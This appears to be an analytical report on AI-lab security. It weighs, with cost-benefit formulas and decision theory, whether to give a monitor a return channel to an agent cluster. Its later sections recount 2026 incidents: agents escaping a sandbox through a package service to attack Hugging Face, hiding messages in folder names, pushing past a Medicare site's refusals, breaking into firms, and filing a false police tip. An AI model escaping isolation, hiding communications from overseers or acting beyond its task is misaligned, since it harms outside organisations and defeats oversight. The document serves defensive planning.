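Cisco's Secure Firewall Management Center is further along the same scale, because administrators use it to manage their firewalls from one place. Whoever controls it can presumably change the rules that guard the network. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in Cisco FMC and Cisco SCC Firewall* (Paganini, 2026) described a flaw that let an outsider with no login run code on the system with full privileges. Amazon found that a ransomware gang had been using that flaw since 26 January 2026, 36 days before Cisco disclosed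 it (Help Net Security, *Cisco FMC flaw was exploited by Interlock weeks before patch (CVE-2026-20131)*). In July, Cisco disclosed that attackers were already exploiting another flaw in the same product, involving built-in credentials (ThaiCERT, *Cisco Warns of Static Credential Vulnerability in Secure Firewall Management Center*, 2026).

NCSC advises that monitoring systems should have no direct control over the plant. This advice is based on separation of duties, the principle that no single system, role or person should have complete control over a critical function.

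A password that lets a monitoring tool read a machine's status may also let it change the machine's settings, and nobody looking at the dashboard would know. NCSC accepts some power to intervene. At important network boundaries, it sees a place for both intrusion detection systems, which only raise an alarm, and intrusion prevention systems, which can also block malicious traffic. A stop line can likewise interrupt the cluster but cannot give it new instructions, whereas a tool that can rewrite a firewall's rules has much more power.

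NCSC recommends copying a plant's operating records over a one-way link to a second database, so that office systems can query the records without being given control of the plant. The laboratory could do the same with a log server in the monitoring room. Analysts could search it as often as they liked without a password for the cluster, but they would find only what the cluster had recorded.

The product's label is therefore a poor guide to its risk. An operator should check what an intruder could make the cluster do with each credential the monitor holds and each piece of its software on the cluster. An intruder could do so much through Orion that CISA later defined affected networks to include any whose machines trusted Orion or shared account credentials with it.

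### Why the cases do not give a rate

Counts of incidents like these are hard to turn into an annual probability, because published cases rarely include the number of organisations using the product. Ten known intrusions through a product in a year would be a rate of 1% if 1,000 organisations used it, but 0.01% if 100,000 did. To enter CISA's catalogue, a flaw needs an official identifier, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on how to deal with it, regardless of how many installations ran safely.

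The 8.5 million devices affected by the CrowdStrike accident were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but most Windows machines don't run Falcon. An operator deciding whether to accept Falcon's updates would instead want to know what share of those updates cause a crash.

The count of intrusions is also unreliable because some go unnoticed. This is a particular problem with monitoring tools, since the compromised tool may be the one meant to detect the intrusion. Amazon found the 36 days of attacks on Cisco's firewall manager with the help of decoy systems, which many organisations don't have.

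Counting every flaw on an official list of exploited vulnerabilities could overstate the harm done. CISA (2025) added the Wazuh flaw to its catalogue in June 2025, and SecurityWeek reported that Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, had seen attempts against its decoys since March. The Western Australian government had received no reports of attacks on its own networks. In *Addressing the CVE-2025-24016 vulnerability*, Wazuh maintained that an attacker needed administrator credentials and that none of its customers had been harmed. Wazuh has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is compatible with Akamai's observations, since attacks on decoys don't harm customers.

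Counting serious flaws instead would be worse, because a serious flaw may have no known attacks. Cal-CSIC's *Fortinet FortiSIEM OS Command Injection Vulnerability* describes a flaw in another security-monitoring product. The flaw has the same severity score as Splunk's, 9.8 out of 10, but Cal-CSIC knew of no attacks that used it at the time. Published records also overrepresent failures, because agencies don't issue emergency directives about monitoring tools that work properly.

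Even an accurate rate of attacks and failures for these products might not apply to the laboratory's channel. Orion was a large program with wide access, and it gave attackers a route into many organisations through one supplier. A channel that accepts only 100-byte requests from a fixed menu has much less code that could fail, and an attacker who breaks it reaches only one organisation. But a state may find the laboratory worth attacking individually, and fewer outside researchers will look for flaws in a channel that only one laboratory uses. None of the cases above involved AI agents attacking the monitor that watched them. I expect a narrow channel to be safer than Orion was, but these incidents aren't enough to estimate how much safer.

 

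The laboratory's own history is no substitute. Even if the staff would have noticed every compromise, five years without a known one can't rule out a 45% chance of compromise each year at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of five years without a compromise (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The incidents are much better evidence of what happens after a monitor is compromised than of how likely a compromise is. They justify planning for a compromise that goes undetected for weeks, and for an intruder who uses every power the monitor has. The operator still has to judge the probability of compromise for the particular channel, and should therefore try a wide range of values in the calculation that follows.

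## Comparing the detection gained with the risk added

A return channel may save a little money in most years by catching harmful episodes that a one-way monitor misses, and then cause a very large loss in one year. An operator can compare the savings with the loss by expressing both in dollars per year.

### The inequality and the break-even probability

Suppose the monitored system produces *a* harmful episodes a year, each causing a loss *L* if nobody intervenes. Timely detection avoids a share *r* of that loss, since some damage has usually happened by then. With monitoring coverage *d*, the operator saves *a·r·L·d* a year. If coverage is *d₁* under the best one-way alternative and *d₂* with a return channel, adding the channel saves another *a·r·L·(d₂ − d₁)* a year.

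The channel costs *K* a year to run, including the staff time spent on extra alerts. Let *q* be the chance in any one year that somebody uses the channel to cause a compromise, and *M* the loss that follows. The risk then costs q·M a year on average, so the channel is worth adding when

a·r·L·(d₂ − d₁) > q·M + K.

Only harm that strict isolation would have prevented belongs in q. An intruder who could have reached the cluster just as easily through an administrator's laptop does not increase q.

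Of the eight quantities, q is usually the hardest to estimate. It helps to work out first how large q could be before the channel stopped being worthwhile. This *break-even probability* is

q* = (a·r·L·(d₂ − d₁) − K) ÷ M.

The following values are invented, for an operator whose agents cause fewer but costlier episodes than those in the test laboratory.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Harmful episodes a year, a | 2 |
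| Loss from each, L | $5 million |
| Share of the loss that timely detection avoids, r | 0.6 |
| Coverage under the best one-way alternative, d₁ | 0.70 |
| Coverage with the return channel, d₂ | 0.85 |
| Loss from a compromise through the channel, M | $200 million |
| Running cost, K | $0.1 million a year |

Perfect coverage would save $6 million a year (2 × 0.6 × $5 million), so 15 extra percentage points of coverage are worth $0.9 million. Subtracting the running cost leaves $0.8 million, which is 0.4% of $200 million. The channel is therefore worth adding if the chance of a compromise is below 0.4% a year, or one compromise every 250 years.

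### A channel that passes one test and fails the next

Suppose the operator's best estimate of q is 0.2%. The channel then costs $0.5 million a year and gains $0.9 million, so it passes.

The staff then realise that a one-way monitor can do better than 70%. A better local rule for choosing records, and a second reader for each suspicious transcript, would raise coverage to 80%. Coverage with the return channel would still be only 85%, because the channel mostly catches the same episodes as these improvements. Its gain falls to $0.3 million and the break-even probability to 0.1%, so the channel is no longer justified. The cost of the improvements doesn't enter the comparison if the operator would make them with or without the channel. Even if the improvements also raised coverage with the channel to 88%, the break-even probability would be 0.19%, still slightly too low.

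The channel that fails this comparison would probably look like a success. Over ten years it would catch one extra episode on average, saving $3 million, and cost $1 million to run. There is a 98% chance that nobody would misuse it in that time, and the staff would then see an average net saving of $2 million. The other 2% is the chance of losing $200 million, which makes the average loss from misuse $4 million. A decade of good results is therefore weak evidence that the operator made the right choice.

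An operator should also compare each channel with the next narrower one. In the earlier case where a one-way monitor really can't exceed 70% coverage, a fixed menu of requests might reach 82% with q at 0.1%, and a brokered session 85% with q at 0.3%. If both cost $0.1 million a year to run and M is the same, the session passes the test against the diode, with a net gain of $0.2 million a year. But the menu's net gain is $0.42 million a year, because moving from the menu to the session adds $0.18 million of detection and $0.4 million of risk.

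M also depends on the channel, since an intruder can use a stop line only to halt the cluster. If a malicious halt costs $2 million, and the line adds three percentage points of coverage for $0.05 million a year, the break-even value of q is 6.5%. An operator who knows very little about q might still be confident that it is below 6.5%.

### When nobody acts on the alert

Detections save money only if somebody can act on them. An alert at three in the morning is useless if the only person authorised to cut off a session is asleep. Suppose nobody can act on half of the channel's extra detections, so that the average r across all the extra detections is 0.3 instead of 0.6. In the baseline example, the gain halves to $0.45 million and break-even drops to 0.175%.

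Improving response may be a better investment than adding the return channel. For an operator who has already raised one-way coverage to 80%, a night shift that increased r from 0.6 to 0.7 would save $0.8 million a year (2 × $5 million × 0.80 × 0.1), before the cost of the shift. The extra five points of coverage from the return channel would save $0.3 million.

The value of r may also differ between arrangements. Episodes that analysts recognise only after several follow-up questions tend to be further along by the time anyone acts, so r may be lower for the extra detections than for the rest. But a channel that includes a stop line can speed up the response to episodes that a one-way monitor would also have caught, so the simple inequality undervalues it. With a separate r for each arrangement, the gain is a·L·(r₂·d₂ − r₁·d₁). If r rises from 0.60 to 0.65 in the baseline example, the gain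 is about $1.3 million and break-even is about 0.6%.

The two coverage figures, which come from following episodes through the five stages described earlier, are uncertain too. An operator who estimates them by staging harmless imitations of attacks needs about 440 imitations under each arrangement before a difference between 80% and 85% exceeds the usual 95% margin of error. Running the same imitations under both arrangements would reduce that number, but few operators will stage hundreds, so a claimed gain of five points may not be real.

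### A compromise that blinds the monitor

In the inequality, d₂ and q are separate quantities, but an intruder who uses the channel from the monitoring room may also control the monitor and so be able to switch off its alarms.

The direct effect on coverage is small. If every compromise left the monitor blind for a full year, average coverage would be 0.85 × (1 − q), and break-even in the baseline example would fall only from 0.40% to 0.39%. Some of that blindness isn't due to the channel, since a diode wouldn't prevent it.

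The effect on M can be much larger. Suppose a compromise costs $50 million if the staff catch it early and $200 million if they don't. The monitor won't report an intruder who controls it, so the average loss is closer to $200 million, which puts break-even near 0.4%. An operator who assumed that the monitor would catch 85% of compromises, as it does other harmful episodes, would calculate an average loss of $72.5 million and a break-even of 1.1%, overstating the tolerable risk almost threefold.

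The cluster's staff could log every incoming request on a machine that the monitoring room can't reach, and have someone outside that room read the log. CISA similarly required agencies that kept Orion to send its logs to a separate system. This might bring M back down by catching the intruder earlier, but it wouldn't lower q.

### Seven hundred and fifty years without a compromise

Because q can't be estimated from the incidents in the last section, an operator might hope to estimate it from a clean record. If the chance of a compromise is q each year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/q, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/*n*.

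In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 operations without complications. For the laboratory's five clean years, the rule would give 60%, whereas the exact limit is 45%. To show that q is below 0.4%, the operator needs about 750 clean *channel-years*, the total years of operation across all similar channels. To show that q is below the 0.1% break-even, the operator needs about 3,000.

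A supplier with 750 customers could collect the data in a year. But one malicious update could reach all 750 at once, so their experiences are not independent and may provide little more evidence than a single observation. A year without reported compromises is also evidence of safety only if somebody would have noticed a compromise.

The requirement is so demanding partly because it is based on using the 95% limit as an estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warned against using that limit in further calculations, and gave the example of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for. With a false-positive rate of 3 in 13,000, the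 limit from the rule of three, the chance that Casey had it was 1.8%. Winkler and his co-authors combined the programme's record with expert knowledge of the test to estimate a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which raised the chance to 5.3%. Using the higher false-positive rate, which might seem cautious, therefore made it look less likely that she was sick.

A high estimate of q can mislead in the same way, because it leads the operator to refuse the channel and let more harmful episodes through, even though it seems cautious. Since q enters the inequality only through q·M, the right value to use is the average of q, weighted by how probable the operator thinks each value is.

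That average depends on a *prior*, a statement of which values seemed plausible before the data came in. If every value from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible, the average after n clean channel-years is 1/(n + 2), which falls to 0.4% after about 250. Winkler and colleagues consider such a prior unrealistic, because it gives even odds that the probability is above 50%. They prefer a prior based on real knowledge. A security engineer who starts with an average of 0.5%, and gives that judgement as much weight as 100 channel-years of data, needs 25 clean channel-years to reach 0.4%. A colleague who starts at 1%, with the same weight, needs 150. Most of the difference between these figures and 750 comes from judgement, so the engineers should write down their reasons.

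Splitting q into two probabilities gives the operator more evidence. The channel causes a compromise if an intruder takes over the monitor and then manages to use the channel. Nobody can observe the first event often, but testers can rehearse the second by starting with full control of a monitor and trying to harm a copy of the cluster. Suppose the monitor has run for 20 years without a known takeover, and 30 such tests have all failed. The exact 95% upper limits are 13.9% and 9.5%, and their product is 1.3%, well above break-even. If the operator instead uses averages from the uniform prior, 1/22 and 1/32, the product is 0.14%, well below break-even. The gap arises because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains, combining probabilities from the rule of three compounds their pessimism, making the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. The lower figure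 is the better basis for the inequality, but the operator should raise it if the hired testers are less capable than the real adversary.

### Choosing without a trusted value of q

Suppose that after this work, the engineers agree only that q lies between 0 and 0.6%, with 0.2% as the best estimate. In the baseline example, with one-way coverage at 70%, the operator loses an average of $5.8 million a year behind the diode, whatever q is. With the channel, the average annual loss is $5.0 million plus q·M, which ranges from $5.0 million to $6.2 million.

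Following the inequality minimises *expected loss*, the average loss over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With q at 0.2%, the channel's expected loss is $5.4 million, so the operator should add the channel. Abraham Wald gave this approach a general form. He wrote in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) that a rule that minimises average risk can be regarded as optimal if the decision-maker knows the prior. An operator who makes many such decisions with sound probabilities will also lose the least in the long run. But Wald thought the prior was usually unknown, and in many problems might not exist.

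When the prior is unknown, Wald considered it reasonable, in general, to use *minimax*, which means choosing the option whose greatest possible risk is smallest. This gives the operator a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone's best guess. Here the worst case is $5.8 million with the diode and $6.2 million with the channel, so an operator using minimax would keep the isolation.

The weakness of deciding by the worst case is that evidence may never change the answer. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, imagined someone about to climb a ladder that might be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit, a fall costs 10, and using a sound ladder gains 1. A person who minimises the worst outcome will throw the ladder away, no matter how many tests indicate that it is sound. Likewise, as long as q could be 0.6%, opening the channel after favourable tests has a worse worst case than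 never opening it, so the tests are pointless. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proved a similar result for a class of policy choices in which even unlimited data can't settle which option is better. In those cases, a rule that maximises the worst-case benefit keeps the status quo, whatever the data show.

Savage's version compares each option with the best choice the operator could have made had q been known. Many people call the difference *regret*, though Savage found the word too emotional and called it loss. Under *minimax regret*, the operator chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest. If q is zero, keeping the diode costs $0.8 million more than necessary. If q is 0.6%, adding the channel costs $0.4 million more than necessary. Minimax regret therefore favours the channel, and would until the top of the range reached 0.8%,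 twice the break-even probability.

Savage thought minimax regret attractive when the greatest regret is small. Someone who follows the rule can tell a critic the most they could lose by their choice, and the critic may be unable to say the same of the alternative. However, the rule ignores how likely the extremes are. Savage's example was an even-money bet, in the 1950s, that American cars would have abandoned the internal combustion engine by 1970. Under minimax regret, one would toss a coin to decide, although betting against it was obviously sensible. In the preface to the later edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statistics.

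The full rule allows a random choice for the channel too, and adding it with a probability of two-thirds minimizes the greatest regret. A random decision would be awkward to explain to an auditor, so an operator with 30 similar clusters could more sensibly put channels on 20 of them.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule between the extremes. The decision-maker keeps a set of plausible priors, calculates each option's expected value under every prior, and judges the option by the lowest value. Suppose three engineers put the average of q at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. Under the least favourable estimate, the expected loss with the channel is $5.6 million, compared with $5.8 million without it, so the operator adds the channel. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if following this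 rule. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who is indifferent between two options must like a mixture of them at least as much as either.

The rule allows for disagreement without assuming the worst imaginable value, but it gives the most pessimistic engineer a veto. If a fourth engineer put the average at 0.5%, the channel's expected loss would be $6.0 million, and the operator would keep the diode even if the other three were better informed.

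| Rule | Figure it compares | One-way | With the channel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Average yearly loss, with q at 0.2% | $5.8m | $5.4m | Add the channel |
| Minimax | Highest average loss in the range | $5.8m | $6.2m | Keep the isolation |
| Minimax regret | Greatest regret in the range | $0.8m | $0.4m | Add the channel |
| Maxmin expected utility | Average loss under the least favourable of three priors | $5.8m | $5.6m | Add the channel |

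The choice of rule matters only when the range of q includes the break-even probability. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls an option "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's. The first three engineers all put q below 0.4%, so they can agree on the channel without agreeing on q. When the fourth engineer is included, neither option is best under every prior, so somebody has to choose a rule.

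Expected loss, calculated with an honest average for q, is a good default when the operator could survive losing M. It uses all the evidence, and a pessimist can't settle the question just by naming a high number. It is less convincing when losing M would ruin the operator or harm many other people, which a later section covers. If the two options come out nearly equal, the diode has the advantage, because the operator can add a channel later but can't recover a stolen model.

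### Turning the comparison into a written decision

The operator can record all this in the business case that NCSC recommends as the first step towards any new connection to industrial plant. NCSC lists six items to include, and asks operators to store the document centrally and return to it throughout the design. The table shows a completed business case for the channel that failed, with one-way coverage at 80% and q at 0.2%.

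| Item | Entry for the return channel |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Analysts want to request session records that the diode does not carry. The best one-way alternative already reaches 80% coverage. |
| Business benefit | Five more points of coverage, worth $0.3 million a year if staff can act on the alerts. |
| Risk tolerance | The average estimate of q must be below 0.1% a year. |
| Potential impacts | An intruder in the monitoring room could harm the cluster while hiding the evidence. Estimated loss: $200 million. |
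| Introduced dependencies | Analysts may come to rely on requests, and coverage would then fall if the channel had to close. |
| Senior accountability | A named executive who answers for both missed episodes and compromises. |
| *Decision* | *Refuse the channel. Reconsider if new evidence puts q below 0.1%, or if a narrower channel would reduce M.* |

NCSC advises operators to define the risk thresholds in the business case, so that they can measure later decisions against agreed limits. This matters because small changes to the inputs can reverse the decision. Suppose a supporter of the channel raises the number of episodes from 2 to 2.5, r from 0.60 to 0.65, and the gain in coverage from five points to seven. None of these changes looks dishonest, but break-even rises from 0.1% to 0.23%, and the channel passes. The operator should therefore fix the inputs, the threshold and the decision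 rule before anyone estimates q. NCSC also wants the reasoning to be auditable, so the document should include the evidence and plausible range for each number.

The inequality covers dependencies least well. NCSC is concerned that a new connection may make a system rely on outside services and so be harder to isolate during an incident. Analysts who can request any record may stop maintaining the local rules that choose records for them. If the operator then has to disconnect the channel, coverage could fall below the 80% that the one-way monitor used to reach. A stop line that needs a steady signal also makes the cluster depend on the monitoring room, because a power cut there would halt the cluster. NCSC recommends asking what would happen if a link failed, and whether staff have a tested way of working without it. The operator could test this by closing the return channel for a week and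 measuring how many staged episodes the analysts still detect.

The head of monitoring would get credit for every extra detection, while the people who run the cluster would suffer most from a compromise. Each has a reason to bias the estimates, so the senior risk owner should be someone who is accountable for both missed detections and compromises.

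## How the capability of the monitored system changes the comparison

The figures in the last section's baseline example apply to one generation of agents. A laboratory that switches to more capable agents has to estimate the figures again, and there are two opposing arguments about how they will change.

One argument is that a more capable agent does more harm when nobody catches it, and its records are harder to judge, so the ability to ask questions becomes more valuable. The other is that the same agent is better at exploiting any connection it can influence, so the return channel becomes more dangerous. Both can be true because they mostly concern different quantities in the inequality.

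### Costlier misses and harder records

L, the loss from each harmful episode, is probably larger for a more capable agent. An agent that can break into another company's servers can cause a larger loss than one that can only corrupt its own files.

Greater capability probably also lowers d₁, the coverage under the best one-way alternative. A capable agent works through long tasks in many plausible steps. Any one step, such as copying a file, has more possible explanations than it would for a clumsy agent, so each record provides less evidence.

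In the earlier example, a monitor that could request records needed about 16 records to reach a verdict, and a monitor behind a diode needed about 23. If an analyst has time to read 35 records from each suspicious session, both monitors succeed. If more capable agents halve the evidence in each record, the monitors need about 32 and 46 records, and only the one that can make requests succeeds. If the evidence halves again, they need about 64 and 92, and both fail.

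A return channel may add the most coverage when the monitored agent is moderately capable, because analysts can catch weak agents without the channel and may miss very strong ones even with it.

There is some evidence that transcripts alone can mislead. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos* reported that when Anthropic examined the internal processing of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found some signals linked to concealment and strategic manipulation that did not always show in the model's responses. An analyst who reads only the responses would miss these signals, and so would one who uses a return channel to request more text. Both need the model's internal values, which a copy of the model in the monitoring room can largely recompute without a return channel. The finding therefore supports better telemetry more than it supports two-way access.

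Capability also tends to raise M, the loss from a compromise through the channel, which offsets part of the effect of the increase in L. A more capable model is worth more to a thief, and an intruder who takes over the cluster can use better agents. If L and M both double in the baseline example, the break-even probability rises only from 0.4% to 0.425%.

### A more skilled adversary on the line

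More capable agents raise q, the yearly chance that somebody uses the channel to cause a compromise, but only part of q depends on the agents. An intelligence service that has broken into the monitoring room can misuse the channel whichever model the cluster runs. Suppose outsiders account for 0.15 percentage points of the baseline q of 0.2%, and agents for the other 0.05. If new agents are ten times as likely to cause a compromise as the old ones, q rises to 0.65%. If they are forty times as likely, it rises to 2.15%.

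How much q rises depends on the kind of channel. A more skilled agent may be better at writing transcripts that deceive the monitor, but it still can't send a 101-byte message through a circuit that accepts only 100 bytes. The danger probably grows fastest with brokered sessions and full two-way connections, because the agents' replies reach complicated software at the other end.

A malicious halt does about the same harm however capable the agents are, so if a stop line still adds as much coverage as before, its break-even probability stays at 6.5%. This means q can rise much further before reaching break-even than it can with a wider channel.

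Greater capability can also reduce d₂, the coverage with the return channel. More capable agents may be better at inferring from the analysts' requests what the analysts suspect. They may also take over the machine that answers those requests and return false answers, even to good questions.

### The baseline with more capable agents

Suppose the new agents lower one-way coverage from 70% to 40%, and coverage with the return channel from 85% to 70%. Also suppose that the number of harmful episodes, the loss from each and the share of that loss that timely detection avoids stay the same. The table compares the old and new agents at two values of q.

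| | Old agents, q = 0.2% | New agents, q = 0.5% | New agents, q = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage behind the diode, d₁ | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Coverage with the channel, d₂ | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Yearly gain from extra detections | $0.9m | $1.8m | $1.8m |
| Expected yearly loss through the channel | $0.4m | $1.0m | $4.0m |
| Running cost | $0.1m | $0.1m | $0.1m |
| Net result of adding the channel | +$0.4m | +$0.7m | −$2.3m |

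The gain doubles because the difference in coverage doubles, from 15 percentage points to 30, even though both monitors have become worse. Coverage with the channel is now only 70%, the same as the diode allowed with the old agents.

The break-even probability is now 0.85%. If q rises to 0.5%, the channel is more worthwhile than before, although the chance of a compromise has more than doubled. If q rises to 2%, the operator should refuse the channel.

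The answer therefore depends on whether the gain or the risk grows faster. If capability multiplies the gain by *g* and the expected loss through the channel by *h*, the channel stays worthwhile, in millions of dollars a year, as long as

0.9g > 0.4h + 0.1.

When the gain doubles, the channel still passes if the risk grows by a factor of up to 4.25. But even a comfortable margin can disappear quickly. If each new generation of agents doubled the gain and tripled the risk, the channel would pass with the next generation, with a gain of $1.8 million against a risk of $1.3 million. It would narrowly fail with the generation after that, with a gain of $3.6 million against a risk of $3.7 million.

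The gain also has less room to grow. The difference between d₂ and d₁ can't exceed 1, so it can grow less than sevenfold from 0.15. The probability q could grow 500-fold from 0.2% before reaching 1. The gain can grow further only if harmful episodes become more frequent or more costly, or if staff get better at acting on alerts. An operator who expects agents to keep improving should therefore be wary of a wide channel that passes only because one-way coverage has recently fallen.

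### The July attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents caused harm outside several test environments. These incidents give some evidence about how effectively capable agents exploit connections and how quickly companies notice.

The most serious incident happened at OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a highly capable internal research model, comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards. The tests ran in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and the rest of the company. Software controls enforced that isolation, but the agents could still reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and they escaped by exploiting flaws in it.

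According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

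OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack somewhat by accident. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. By then, eleven days had passed since the agents reached the internet, and six since the attack ended.

There had been earlier signs:

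- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it was not allowed to, and exchanging messages through the package service.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
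- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and restricted it, and the tests resumed two days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside review by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, covered only 7 to 13 July, so the evidence for the earliest warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

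The failure was mostly one of response, and a diode does not explain these delays. The staff could intervene in the test environment, as they did on 5 July, and on 27 June they already understood much of what was happening. The ability to ask another question would have added little that day, and a stop line would have been useless because they had decided not to stop the test. In the inequality, r represents response as the share of the loss that timely detection avoids. If r falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in the reworked example, the channel's gain drops from $1.8 million to $0.3 million. The channel then fails the inequality even at the old q of 0.2%, because its risk and running cost total $0.5 million.

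OpenAI says the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the company could have improved its monitoring a good deal with software it already had, before considering any new connection.

### What the agents did with a package service

The same incident gives stronger support to the argument that capable agents make any channel more dangerous. They found previously unknown flaws in commercial software and then used flaws in another company's systems, so their ability to exploit a connection is no longer hypothetical. (The models lacked their usual safeguards, and a product with those safeguards in place might behave differently. But a laboratory that measures what its agents are capable of will often want the safeguards off.)

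The message board is just as relevant to a return channel. On 12 May, an agent that needed an unavailable file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Others found notes there the next day and began to write their own. They used access that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they did not need a security flaw.

In early July, OpenAI restricted the kinds of request agents could make to the service. On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents found another way to leave messages, in folder names. They then developed a protocol for sorting messages, sharing files and settling conflicts between agents. The agents that started this second message board had trained while the first was available, so they may have learned from the earlier lapse to look for another.

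This covert channel ran between agents and did not involve the monitor. Still, an operator who designs a return channel should assume that agents will look for unintended uses. A folder name can hold a whole sentence, whereas a well-designed acknowledgement carries almost nothing except its timing, so the example is stronger evidence against channels that can carry a lot of information than against all channels. It also shows why restricting one use of a connection may not be enough if the connection can still carry free text.

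### Longer delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 18 June, about three weeks before the agents reached the internet in the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During an internal evaluation, the agent was looking for information on public spending on medicines, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*. The site repeatedly refused its requests, and the agent tried other methods until one worked. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The Australian government had found no evidence that the agent reached personal data.

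The task apparently required the agent to use public websites, so the access was probably not an escape from isolation. The agent got past the website's controls rather than OpenAI's. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing OpenAI's account, says the company discovered the access in mid-August while reviewing earlier tests because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notified the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

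Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the earliest dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the organisations had known about any of them until the review. In one, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and took several hundred rows of data.

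A fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch. The company found that batch in August while preparing material for METR.

In these four cases, an outside partner had built the test environments and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access". Physical isolation prevents this kind of misconfiguration.

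In October, Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents. In one, on 18 July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic did not discover this until 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police website had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the investigators.

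The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen live webpages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report that the model's instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The test gave the model live access to the web, so no isolation failed.

| Incident | Date | What kept the agents in | Discovery by the company | Delay |
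|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Software controls, which the agents bypassed | 19 July | 11 days from first internet access |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare website | 18 June | Apparently nothing, since the task used public websites | Mid-August | About 8 weeks |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | A software setting, wrongly configured | Late July | Up to about 3 months |
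| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a system | January | A software setting, wrongly configured | August | About 7 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | 18 July | Nothing, since the test used live webpages | 28 September | 72 days |

These accounts document weak isolation and late detection, but none describes a diode around the agents or between them and their monitor. They therefore provide no evidence of how much coverage a diode would have removed or a return channel would have restored. A telemetry diode alone would not have prevented any of the incidents, because the agents reached the internet through other connections. The operators would also have had to remove or physically block those connections.

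Detection delays have no simple relationship to capability either. A small model's false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, while OpenAI noticed the far more sophisticated attack on Hugging Face after 11 days. A single web form submission is easier to overlook than an attack on a company's servers, which leaves more traces and gives the victim good reason to investigate.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case that does not belong in the table. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure of isolation.

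### The evidence was already in the transcripts

Anthropic found its first four incidents by scanning stored transcripts, without needing to question the agents. A monitor behind a diode could have found them in the same records, and months earlier if somebody had set up the scan. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI also reconstructed much of the agents' reasoning afterwards. These cases count against the claim that capable agents are already too hard to judge from passive records.

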